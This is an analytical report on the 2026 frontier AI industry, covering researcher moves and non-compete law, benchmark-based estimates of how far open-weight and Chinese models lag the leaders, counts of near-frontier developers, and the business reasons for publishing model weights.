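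New companies keep appearing, including Discovery Loop, whose four founders, Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, were all AI leaders at Google (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*). Dean (2026) says in *Our Seed Round* that the company began in August 2026, has 43 people and is already running experiments on a scale comparable to that of much larger organisations. Its $1.2 billion seed round is huge for a three-month-old company, but it is less than the $1.5 billion that Matsuoka estimates for a single frontier training run in 2026.

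Former employers may invest in these companies. Google's parent, Alphabet, invested in Discovery Loop, and Google invested in Mirendil. Two of Mirendil's founders had worked on Google's Gemini models before moving to Anthropic. A leading company can therefore lose researchers and still profit from their work, and perhaps hire them back.

Many departures create no new frontier developer. *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (Dina, 2026) describes an OpenAI researcher who was seeking $200 million for a drug discovery company. He may spread useful methods to another industry but won't add to the number of developers near the frontier.

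### Who hires whom

Researchers often move from developers with a lot of compute to developers with less. Epoch AI gives moves from OpenAI to Mistral as an example. Others go the opposite way, especially from universities to companies, which have much more compute.

Leading AI companies also hire heavily from each other. SignalFire, an investment firm that studies career data, estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to one in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic's fast growth explains part of the imbalance. These moves help explain why the leading companies stay so close in capability, since people who know a method can take it to their next employer.

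Pay differs most for the few researchers every company wants. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth $100 million or more, about as much as Mistral's founders raised to start their company. Such offers can make sense for a company with a large compute budget. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025, so a researcher whose judgement made that compute 1% more productive would have been worth about $41 million a year. At MiniMax, which spent $141 million on research compute in nine months, the same improvement would have been worth $1.4 million. The richest developers can therefore outbid everyone else for the same skill without overpaying.

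The pay gap is smaller for junior researchers, but even after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China, OpenAI and Anthropic pay them about twice as much as DeepSeek. Epoch AI suggests that this is partly why the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked in the United States in 2019 and found that 87 were still there in 2025.

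The 13 who left may matter despite their small number if one experienced person can teach a whole laboratory. A few senior researchers have moved to China. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI the same year for Tencent. They bring recent experience of frontier training, which is hard for their new employers to get any other way.

China's strongest developers don't depend on returning researchers, though. A study by Stanford's Hoover Institution of 201 contributors to DeepSeek's papers found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time in the United States, often only briefly. China also employs a growing share of the world's best AI researchers, up from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022 according to the think tank MacroPolo, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. DeepSeek's staff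 could have gained their know-how by reading, distilling and running many experiments, much as the Soviet designers recreated American skills, but in far less time.

### What the law allows

Most of the leading American developers are in California, where an employer can't stop people from joining a competitor. A state law dating from 1872 voids almost any contract that restrains someone from practising their profession, with exceptions such as the sale of a business. So OpenAI could not have used a non-compete agreement to prevent its staff from founding Anthropic. Since 2024 the law has applied even to contracts signed in another state.

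The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements helps explain why Silicon Valley overtook the technology industry around Boston, because ideas spread between companies as engineers changed jobs. The size of the effect is uncertain. After Michigan began enforcing non-compete agreements in 1985, inventors there changed employers about 8% less than expected from trends elsewhere. The effect of enforcement might be larger in AI, because employers have much more to gain by keeping people.

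Other countries allow more restrictions. China permits non-compete agreements of up to two years for senior and technical staff if the employer pays compensation. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was holding some staff in Britain to paid non-compete agreements of up to a year, twice as long as its reported embargo on strategic papers. Methods in the field become three times as efficient each year, so much of what a researcher knows about particular techniques would be out of date after a year, although judgement and debugging skill would last longer.

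Trade-secret law applies throughout the United States, including California. It protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, such as source code or training data. It does not prevent people from using their general skill and experience, and California's courts have refused to let employers block a job move merely because the employee would inevitably use their secrets. So a researcher may not take a file of successful settings to a new employer, but may arrive with a good sense of which settings to try.

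Recent lawsuits mostly concern copied files. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential material before accepting a job at OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it had hired several employees to obtain xAI's source code and its methods for building data centres quickly. In February 2026 a judge dismissed that complaint because xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI itself had acquired or used the secrets, but allowed xAI to amend it. It is much easier for a company to pursue an individual who downloads files than a rival that benefits from what a new employee knows.

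In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers while setting up a company in China. Much of the stolen material was about running large clusters. The tacit knowledge of the engineers who did this work might have been just as useful to a Chinese company, and hiring them would have been legal.

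### How much know-how is worth without compute

A team with good know-how wastes less of its compute, and the earlier formula for a steady lag gives a rough estimate of how much that helps. Suppose a developer has a tenth of the leader's compute and loses half of it to failed runs and badly chosen experiments. It is then effectively working with a twentieth of the leader's compute, and at *G* = 12 its lag is about 14 months. If experienced recruits prevented all of that waste, the lag would fall to 11 months. If they also brought methods that the leader would otherwise have kept secret for six months, the lag would fall by almost three more months. The total gain of about six months is valuable but doesn't close the gap in compute.

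Sutskever disagrees that compute is such a disadvantage for a small company. In a November 2025 interview he argued that larger developers spend much of their compute on serving customers and on a wide range of products, so Safe Superintelligence's roughly $3 billion left it with enough for research. His argument was more plausible then than a year later. If Anthropic spent 60% of its $9.9 billion compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 on research and training, the same share as in 2025, that was twice what Safe Superintelligence had raised in its first year. Sutskever could still be right if the next major advance depends on a new idea that works in small experiments, as the Transformer did.

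A company with both money and experienced researchers can advance quickly. Musk founded xAI in 2023 with 11 others, mostly from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and built one of the largest clusters of chips in the world. xAI reached the leaderboards soon afterwards. Half of its 12 founders had left by February 2026. Meta also returned to the leaderboards after its hiring spree, though it was already one of the largest buyers of chips. Both companies had a combination of money and experienced people that Inflection, Adept and Mistral lacked, but neither case shows how much of the progress came from the recruits and how much from the compute.

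Job moves have added at least one line of models to the frontier, Anthropic's, and several slightly behind it. Whether they will add another to the frontier depends largely on funding. When Anthropic started, a good team could pay for a frontier model with its first funding round. Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion would cover 11 days of Anthropic's current spending, so it will have to find a much cheaper way to make progress, raise many times more, or work for one of the few companies that can afford to build frontier models.

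## How far behind the followers are, and how many there are

A developer's budget, methods and staff suggest how close to the frontier it could get. Analysts measure how close it actually is by testing one of its models, finding the first leading model that scored at least as high, and counting the time between the two models.

The 93-day lag Raschka found for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came from the Progress Index, which estimates general capability from all of Artificial Analysis' tests, according to the company's *AI Trends*. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. K3.1 Pro had 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Amazon's Ergo had 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June, so Ergo was 177 days behind.

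The lag has gone up and down over the years. Measured on the day each model's weights came out, it was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026. Epoch AI, which averages over several models, also found little change. It put the best open-weight models three months behind in October 2025, or seven points on its own capability index, and reported an average of four months, or eight points, for early 2026. A one-month difference is too small to count as a trend.

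### One follower, several lags

Indexes of this kind rely on item response theory, a method from exam research. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the gap between the model's capability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model succeeds at a task half the time when its capability equals the task's difficulty. With enough results, an analyst can estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this kind of method to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

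The launch of Kimi K3 showed that the choice of tests still matters a great deal. American officials and companies had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, and it entered Artificial Analysis's main Intelligence Index in third place. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the blogger scaling01 calculated K3's lag on two indexes, comparing it with both the nearest leading models and trend lines through many releases.

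| Measure | Lag of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest leading models | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Same index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, when the weights came out | 3.1 months |
| Epoch AI's index, nearest leading models | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Epoch AI's index, trend lines | 6.1 months |

Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and K3 was very good at those. Epoch AI's index includes research-level mathematics, where K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. scaling01 therefore treats the Intelligence Index as a measure of everyday usefulness and Epoch AI's as the better guide to general capability. Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on scaling01's trend lines for the Intelligence Index, but never on those for Epoch AI's.

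Doubleword found a similar split when it repeated its analysis on 18 separate benchmarks. The lag of open-weight models on the coding index fell from 15 months to one or two, so followers seem to have caught up quickly in the skill that sells best. The lag rose moderately on most of the other benchmarks, and the average stayed just under five months throughout.

Another weakness of looking back is that leaders' scores rise in steps. In Epoch AI's data for April 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 scored 149.94 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.16. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.00 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.45 that November. Counting from these two models, GLM-5.1 was eight months behind because GPT-5 had already matched it, while Qwen was five months behind because it had just passed GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro. A difference of 0.22 points thus changed the lag by three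 months, although the margin of error on each score is several points. Trend lines avoid this problem but would hide a sudden change in a follower's progress.

### Tests that developers can't prepare for

Leaked questions and training aimed at benchmarks can inflate scores on public tests. Tests with unpublished questions are harder to prepare for.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that the apparent lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, depended on the choice of benchmarks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were around two months old. On CAISI's nine benchmarks, two of them unpublished, it was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

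| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Translating programs into other languages (unpublished) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (partly unpublished) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

Part of the contrast arises because scores on the older tests are near 100%, which leaves little room for a leading model to score higher. The unpublished tests are also harder. But CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw any results, so it can't have selected tests because DeepSeek did badly on them. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the poor results.

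In CAISI's overall scores, the eight-month lag corresponds to a difference of 460 points, with GPT-5.5 at 1260 and V4 Pro at 800. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

A wider comparison in 2026 drew about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers set score thresholds at regular intervals, usually five percentage points, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each one. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. In both groups, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

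The difference between four to six months and eight to ten is probably somewhat overstated. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open-weight models, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. Some of the tests were also less private for the leaders, since OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath. Even so, the result agrees with CAISI's, and real work may be more like the private tests, because no developer can train on a customer's particular problem in advance. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which collects its research on the subject, gives a similar figure from another unusual test, in which open-weight models were about seven months behind at judging furniture assembly from photographs.

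### Finding and exploiting software flaws

Governments have examined the lag most closely in cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the lag is four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

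The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, that range from beginner to expert level. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on company networks. One requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only about as far in it as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so its estimates may slightly overstate their lag.

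In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next model, six to seven months behind on its own index of cyber tests. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't mean that the lag grew over the summer.

In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 was stronger than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leaders. It completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the best models did so in six or seven. On a test with 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less from them.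 K3 had entered the Intelligence Index in third place a week earlier, so a model can score high overall and still be far behind in one dangerous skill.

### Models that leaders have but don't release

Late releases also make followers look closer than they are, as with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to the model from 24 February 2026, though perhaps to an earlier version. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, and the public got a model of similar capability, Fable 5, on 9 June.

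Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above Fable 5 on the Progress Index when its weights came out on 4 November, so its lag on that day depends on the starting date for the measurement.

| Start of the clock | Lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro at release |
|---|---|
| Public release of Fable 5.1, the first closed model to match its score | 64 days |
| Public release of Fable 5 | 148 days |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview | 211 days |
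| Anthropic's staff start using Mythos Preview | 253 days |

The first row shows how old K3.1 Pro's level of capability was, which is useful to a customer, while the other rows show how long followers took to reach a particular capability, which is useful to a government or a competitor. In July scaling01 had forecast that the fastest-improving Chinese developers would match Mythos about 8.6 to 8.8 months after its announcement, with a plausible range of 6.6 to 12.5. If the Progress Index is right, Moonshot needed only seven months, but the gap could be longer on Epoch AI's broader index, where K3 had done worse.

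Leaders may also test their models for longer before release, which scaling01 thinks could add about a month to the real lag. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Fable 5 as its top model, but nobody could use it at the time, so the best model a customer could buy was weaker than the one listed.

Weak hosting and a lack of tuning make open-weight models look worse than they are, but public benchmarks and late releases probably make them look better by a larger amount. The three-month gap for December 2026 is therefore best read as a lower limit. Six to ten months is more realistic for unfamiliar tasks and for comparisons with the leaders' unreleased models.

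### Counting the developers

The number of near-frontier developers depends on how many months behind the frontier still counts as near. On 3 December 2026, a developer was within three months of the public frontier if its best model beat everything released before 3 September, including Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September. It was within six months if its best model beat everything released before 3 June, including Claude Opus 4.8.

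Raschka's calculation gives exact placements only for Anthropic, Moonshot and Amazon. OpenAI clearly belongs in the shortest window. Artificial Analysis (2026) found on 9 September that GPT-6 Astra tied with Fable 5.1, and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the Intelligence Index in November.

The lags of three other American companies, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google, are harder to estimate. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third, SpaceXAI fourth, Moonshot fifth, Zhipu sixth and Google seventh. Google's Gemini 4 models have probably raised its position since. Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a demanding test of tax work, included models released after that ranking. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts, Meta's Muse Wonder 6%, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 5%, GPT-6 Astra 4.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 3.2%, while Kimi K3 passed none. These pass rates are too low to rank companies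 precisely, but they suggest that all three companies are within six months of the frontier and that some may be within three months.

For companies further behind, the evidence is older. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of Artificial Analysis's ranking from 7 June, lists Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max at 56.6, MiniMax M3 at 54.7, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 53.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 51.5. The first models on that list to reach those levels were GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from February. Even if the four companies had released nothing since June, they would have been nine to ten months behind in December. On the same assumption, Zhipu, which was six to seven months behind on cyber tests in October, would have been about eight months behind.

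| Window on 3 December 2026 | United States | China | Total | Possible additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Anthropic, OpenAI | none | 2 | Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot |
| 6 months | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, Amazon | Moonshot | 7 | Zhipu |
| 12 months | the same six | Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Xiaomi | 12 | Tencent, ByteDance, Thinking Machines Lab, Mistral |

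The number of developers rises from two to 12 as the window widens from three months to a year, and nearly all of those added between six months and a year are Chinese. Mistral, which is French, is the only possible entry from a third country. Its Large 4 model passed none of the tax tasks, but neither did Kimi K3.

Some companies are close to the edge of a window. Moonshot missed the three-month window by two days, though it had been well inside it a month earlier. Amazon, 177 days behind, would leave the six-month window within a week unless it released a better model. A stricter measure would remove more companies. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was almost 16 months old by December, so on that measure DeepSeek's place would depend on its newer models. If the lag on private tests is nearly twice the lag on public ones, most of the developers that are nine or ten months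 behind would fall outside the 12-month window, leaving about seven inside it.

These 12 developers aren't fully independent, either, since some have probably distilled leaders' models and many share published designs.

The number of developers near the frontier doesn't seem to have grown much in a year. In Artificial Analysis' *Q3 2025 State of AI Highlights Report* (2025), four American companies shared the top of the index and "over a dozen others (mostly from China)" were months behind. The company didn't define "months", so the comparison is rough. The leading group has changed, though, since Google fell from the top four in 2025 to seventh place in September 2026.

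### Counting against a fixed line

Counting every developer above a fixed level of capability gives a very different number. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that the number of companies with a model above 50 on the Intelligence Index rose from two to six between early June and mid-July. Anthropic stayed in first place, but its lead over the next company shrank from four points to one. By September, GPT-6 Astra was six points above OpenAI's July model, so a score of 50 was further from the top than it had been in July, but all six companies still had that level of capability.

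Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models will exceed a fixed compute threshold and how many will exceed a relative one, through 2030. Notable models are those that are state of the art, widely cited or otherwise significant. Each new training run counts once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count as one model. The fixed threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which the first model passed in February 2025. The relative threshold is a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run.

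| Projection for 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the computing cluster for the largest run | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models above 10²⁶ operations, running total | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Models above a tenth of the largest run, that year | 3 | 11 | 56 |

On the median path, about 30 models exceed 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 do by 2030, which is the access effect. But the number of models near the largest run grows by only 11% a year, because the largest run keeps getting bigger. Epoch AI assumes it grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, starting from Epoch's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4 in July 2025, a run of 10²⁶ operations would use roughly one five-thousandth as much compute as the largest run by early 2030. A law with a fixed threshold, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's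 AI Act, therefore covers more models every year, and more of them are far from the frontier.

The projection dates from May 2025. Its range of 3 to 56 is wide because the historical trend in the relative count is weak. The projection also counts models rather than developers. If each leading company trained two large models a year, 11 models would come from only five or six companies.

A count of followers based on compute alone can also miss a developer that makes good use of others' work. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about 1% of Epoch's speculative figure for Grok 4. Yet K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 on Epoch's index less than seven months after Grok 4's release, which put Moonshot well within a year of the frontier.

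## Why followers publish their model weights

In early December 2026, Moonshot and Amazon were both within six months of the public frontier, and both let anyone download the model that had got them there. Giving the models away seems strange, because they are expensive to make and other companies can then sell access to them, often without paying the developer.

A developer has already spent the training money by the time it decides whether to publish a model, so the decision depends on how much it could earn by keeping the weights to itself. A leader can charge a premium for the best model and would lose that premium by publishing. A follower gives up less, because its customers can already buy something better elsewhere. In *Open and Closed* (2026), a comparison by the software research firm RedMonk, all 17 Chinese models were open, while 64% of the 42 American models were closed. The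 comparison doesn't cover every model, and Alibaba, for one, keeps its largest models closed.

### What a company gets in return

Publishing a model's weights can win users from a leader. In February 2025 Robin Li, chief executive of the Chinese search company Baidu, told investors that DeepSeek had shown how much publishing helps adoption, because people try an open model out of curiosity. Zhipu used that curiosity in August 2026, when it anonymously released a model as Ox Alpha. After a weekend of enthusiastic reviews, it identified itself as the developer, renamed the model GLM-5.3-Flash and announced very low prices (Fortune, 2026). Such efforts have worked, at least among programmers. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek overtook Google in August as the developer with the most weekly requests on OpenRouter, and eight of the ten models that processed the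 most tokens there were open-weight.

A company may also want models to be cheap because it sells a complement, meaning something people buy along with them. Suppose a business spends $100 a day on an AI agent, with $60 going to a closed model's developer as profit and $40 paying for computing. If a free model does the job as well, the same $100 buys 2.5 times as much computing, and the cloud provider receives the full $100.

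Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, which sells cloud computing, has said that open-source models increase demand for cloud services, "forming a virtuous circle" (quoted in Chinese by 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*). Alibaba's revenue from cloud and computing services reached $7.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 45% more than a year earlier. It is unclear how much of that growth came from open models, since demand for cloud computing has also risen for companies that publish no models.

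Amazon sells cloud computing and its own chips, and its free model, Ergo, runs best on Amazon hardware. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in 2024 that "the cost of compute really matters" as companies use more AI (Fortune, 2024). Ergo produces more than 400 tokens a second on Amazon's standard service and 2,200 on a new Amazon chip that few customers can use yet, according to *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026). Anyone may run the model elsewhere, but *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that it was unclear how easy this would be at first, because Amazon had optimised Ergo for its own hardware.

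Meta's main business is advertising, which complements AI models. In an open letter in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that publishing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to AI models wasn't its business. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform for models, as Meta's apps depend on Apple's.

Recruiting is a less obvious motive. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work, and that publishing earns a company respect and makes it attractive to join. Zuckerberg made a similar point to investors that year. The effect on recruiting is hard to test because well-known companies attract good applicants whether or not they publish.

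Some companies hope that outsiders will improve what they publish. In his letter, Zuckerberg noted that Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data-centre designs, because suppliers standardised on them. Outsiders who work on published models mostly make them easier to run. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Between August 2024 and August 2025, a group that repackages other developers' models for personal computers had the largest share of downloads of models less than a year old, at 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek. Repackaging helps models reach more people, but few outsiders have the hardware to make a model with a trillion weights more capable.

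Publishing weights also helps a developer whose customers don't trust its country. A business that uses a model on a Chinese company's servers sends its data there, but it can run published weights in its own country. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* reports that Airbnb told CNBC its use of Chinese open-weight models was "limited" and ran only through certified providers in the United States. Publishing let the Chinese developers keep a user they would otherwise have lost, but the payment for running the model went to an American host, a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access.

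### How Chinese developers earn money

In October 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Cheryl Wu, a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI, published revenue estimates for six leading Chinese developers. The revenue figures below are annualized from recent months. The ratios of company value to revenue come from Rhodium Group, which 凤凰网 reported in *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

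| Developer | Annual revenue | Company value ÷ revenue | Weights of main models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4.0 billion | not given | mostly closed |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | not given | largest closed, many others published |
| Zhipu | $1.8 billion | 46 | mostly published |
| Moonshot | $1.0 billion | 50 | mostly published |
| DeepSeek | $1.0 billion | 163 | published |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | not given | mostly published |
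| OpenAI | $40 billion | 34 | mostly closed |
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 21 | closed |

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of model access, so they leave out much of what AI contributes to the rest of their business. ByteDance earns the most of the six and publishes the least, but this doesn't prove that closed models earn more, because ByteDance also has far more existing customers than a start-up does.

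A start-up that sells access to an open model faces competition from anyone else who chooses to host it. On 26 August, Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash and offered the model on OpenRouter at half price. Other hosts appeared within hours. There were 12 a day later and 26 by 15 September, eight of them cheaper than Zhipu. In 20 days, Zhipu's share of the model's tokens fell from 88% to 22%, and its daily volume fell by 70% even though total use of the model grew by 17%. DeepSeek is in a similar position. Epoch AI estimates that it receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

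Moonshot uses its licence for Kimi K3 to charge companies that host the model. Any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement. In late August, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and was seeking up to 30% of their K3 revenue, according to Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026), which cites Reuters. Zhipu has signed revenue-sharing agreements with several cloud companies, and in October Amazon added GLM-5.3 to its service under such an agreement.

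The GLM-5.3-Flash figures give a rough idea of what a 30% share could be worth. Suppose customers originally spent $100 a day on the model, every host charges the same price, and Zhipu keeps its average profit margin of about 25% on its own sales.

| | Zhipu's own sales | Other hosts' sales | Zhipu's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $88 | $12 | about $22 |
| 20 days later, hosts pay nothing | about $26 | about $91 | about $6 |
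| 20 days later, hosts pay 30% | about $26 | about $91 | about $34 |

With the payments, Zhipu would make more from other companies' sales than it made when it served nearly all the customers itself, because it wouldn't have to pay for the computing. But a 30% payment is more than Zhipu's own margin, so hosts with similar costs would have to raise their prices, and some customers would leave.

Collecting the money may also be difficult. It isn't settled whether copyright protects model weights, since American law generally requires a human author and an automatic procedure produces the weights. A developer can't easily find out who is running its model or how much they earn from it. The K3 licence also exempts companies that use the model only internally.

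Other sources of income also have limits. Zhipu used to earn most of its money by installing models on the premises of governments, state companies and banks. That work made up 73.7% of its revenue in 2025, at a gross margin of nearly 49%, but only 13.5% in the first half of 2026, because each installation takes staff to deliver and maintain. MiniMax's consumer apps averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, but only about 6% of them paid, and the gross margin was under 5%.

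Investors cover much of the remaining cost. They value DeepSeek at 163 times its revenue and Moonshot at 50 times, which makes sense only if they expect today's free use to become paid use. 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) interprets the valuations this way and cites MiniMax, whose research spending in the first half of 2026 was 2.5 times its revenue. A popular open model may therefore help a start-up most by attracting investors. This works only while share prices stay high, and Rhodium Group thinks the expansion of Chinese AI companies probably depends on the stock market.

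### Companies that changed course

Meta was the best-known publisher of weights until 2025. That July, a year after his letter in favour of openness, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta released its next main model, Muse Spark, in 2026 without publishing the weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions. By December it had released Muse Spark Open, which Amazon (2026) included in a comparison of open-weight models. It solved 28% of Amazon's own software engineering tasks, against 65% for Ergo and 81% for GPT-6 Astra. Meta has therefore gone back to publishing weights, but for a model well below its best.

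Alibaba has moved in the same direction more gradually. It built a large following with its open Qwen models while keeping the biggest ones, sold under the name Max, for its own cloud. In 2026 the head of the Qwen team, Lin Junyang, left. *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine*, from the newsletter aiproem, reports that Lin, who believed in open models, had clashed with Wu, who wanted to earn more from AI. This account of Lin's reasons is second-hand, but if right, it supports Liang's view that openness helps keep researchers. Wu's remark about a virtuous circle suggests that Alibaba won't stop publishing altogether.

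In 2024, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, argued that closed models were more powerful and cheaper to run. He reversed himself after DeepSeek's success, and in June 2025 Baidu published the weights of ten models from the Ernie 4.5 family. That November it launched its next flagship, Ernie 5.0, as a closed model, so Baidu also ended up publishing some models and selling the strongest.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its first open language models since GPT-2. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in January that the company was "on the wrong side of history" about open models, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models*. The release also gave OpenAI a new sales channel. Microsoft's cloud had exclusive rights to OpenAI's paid service, but anyone could host the published models. Amazon, which had never sold an OpenAI product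 before, offered them to its customers at once, according to GeekWire.

More American releases followed in 2026, including Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling in July and Amazon's Ergo on 1 December. Amazon says customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American provider (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and ranked first among American open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks Amazon reported. But it succeeded on only 20.5% of attempts at Amazon's longest tasks, compared with 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.2. Amazon also sells access to Claude, so it can give Ergo away without losing the customers who pay most.

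None of these companies has published a model that was clearly the best in the world at the time. This fits the view that publishing is mainly a follower's strategy, and it suggests that a follower would probably stop publishing if it took the lead.

### What governments want

The Chinese government encourages publication. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan called AI Plus that promotes open-source projects with worldwide influence and encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits. Rhodium estimates that state funds and related institutions supply about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI this year. This support doesn't show that the government ordered companies to publish, since DeepSeek and Alibaba had commercial reasons and began well before the plan. It probably matters more in helping companies wait for revenue.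 BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, notes that the publishing strategy relies largely on future revenue and that profits are weak.

American officials and companies worry that the rest of the world, and their own businesses, will come to rely on Chinese models. Longpre and colleagues found that China's share of downloads of recent models had passed America's by August 2025, at 17.1% to 15.8%. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to publish their models because open models could become global standards in business and research. In August 2026 Microsoft published a letter arguing that American leadership depends on "a strong, open ecosystem" rather than a single frontier model. Microsoft sells cloud computing, so the approach it favors would also serve its commercial interests.

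Others want to restrict Chinese open-weight models because of the same worry. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

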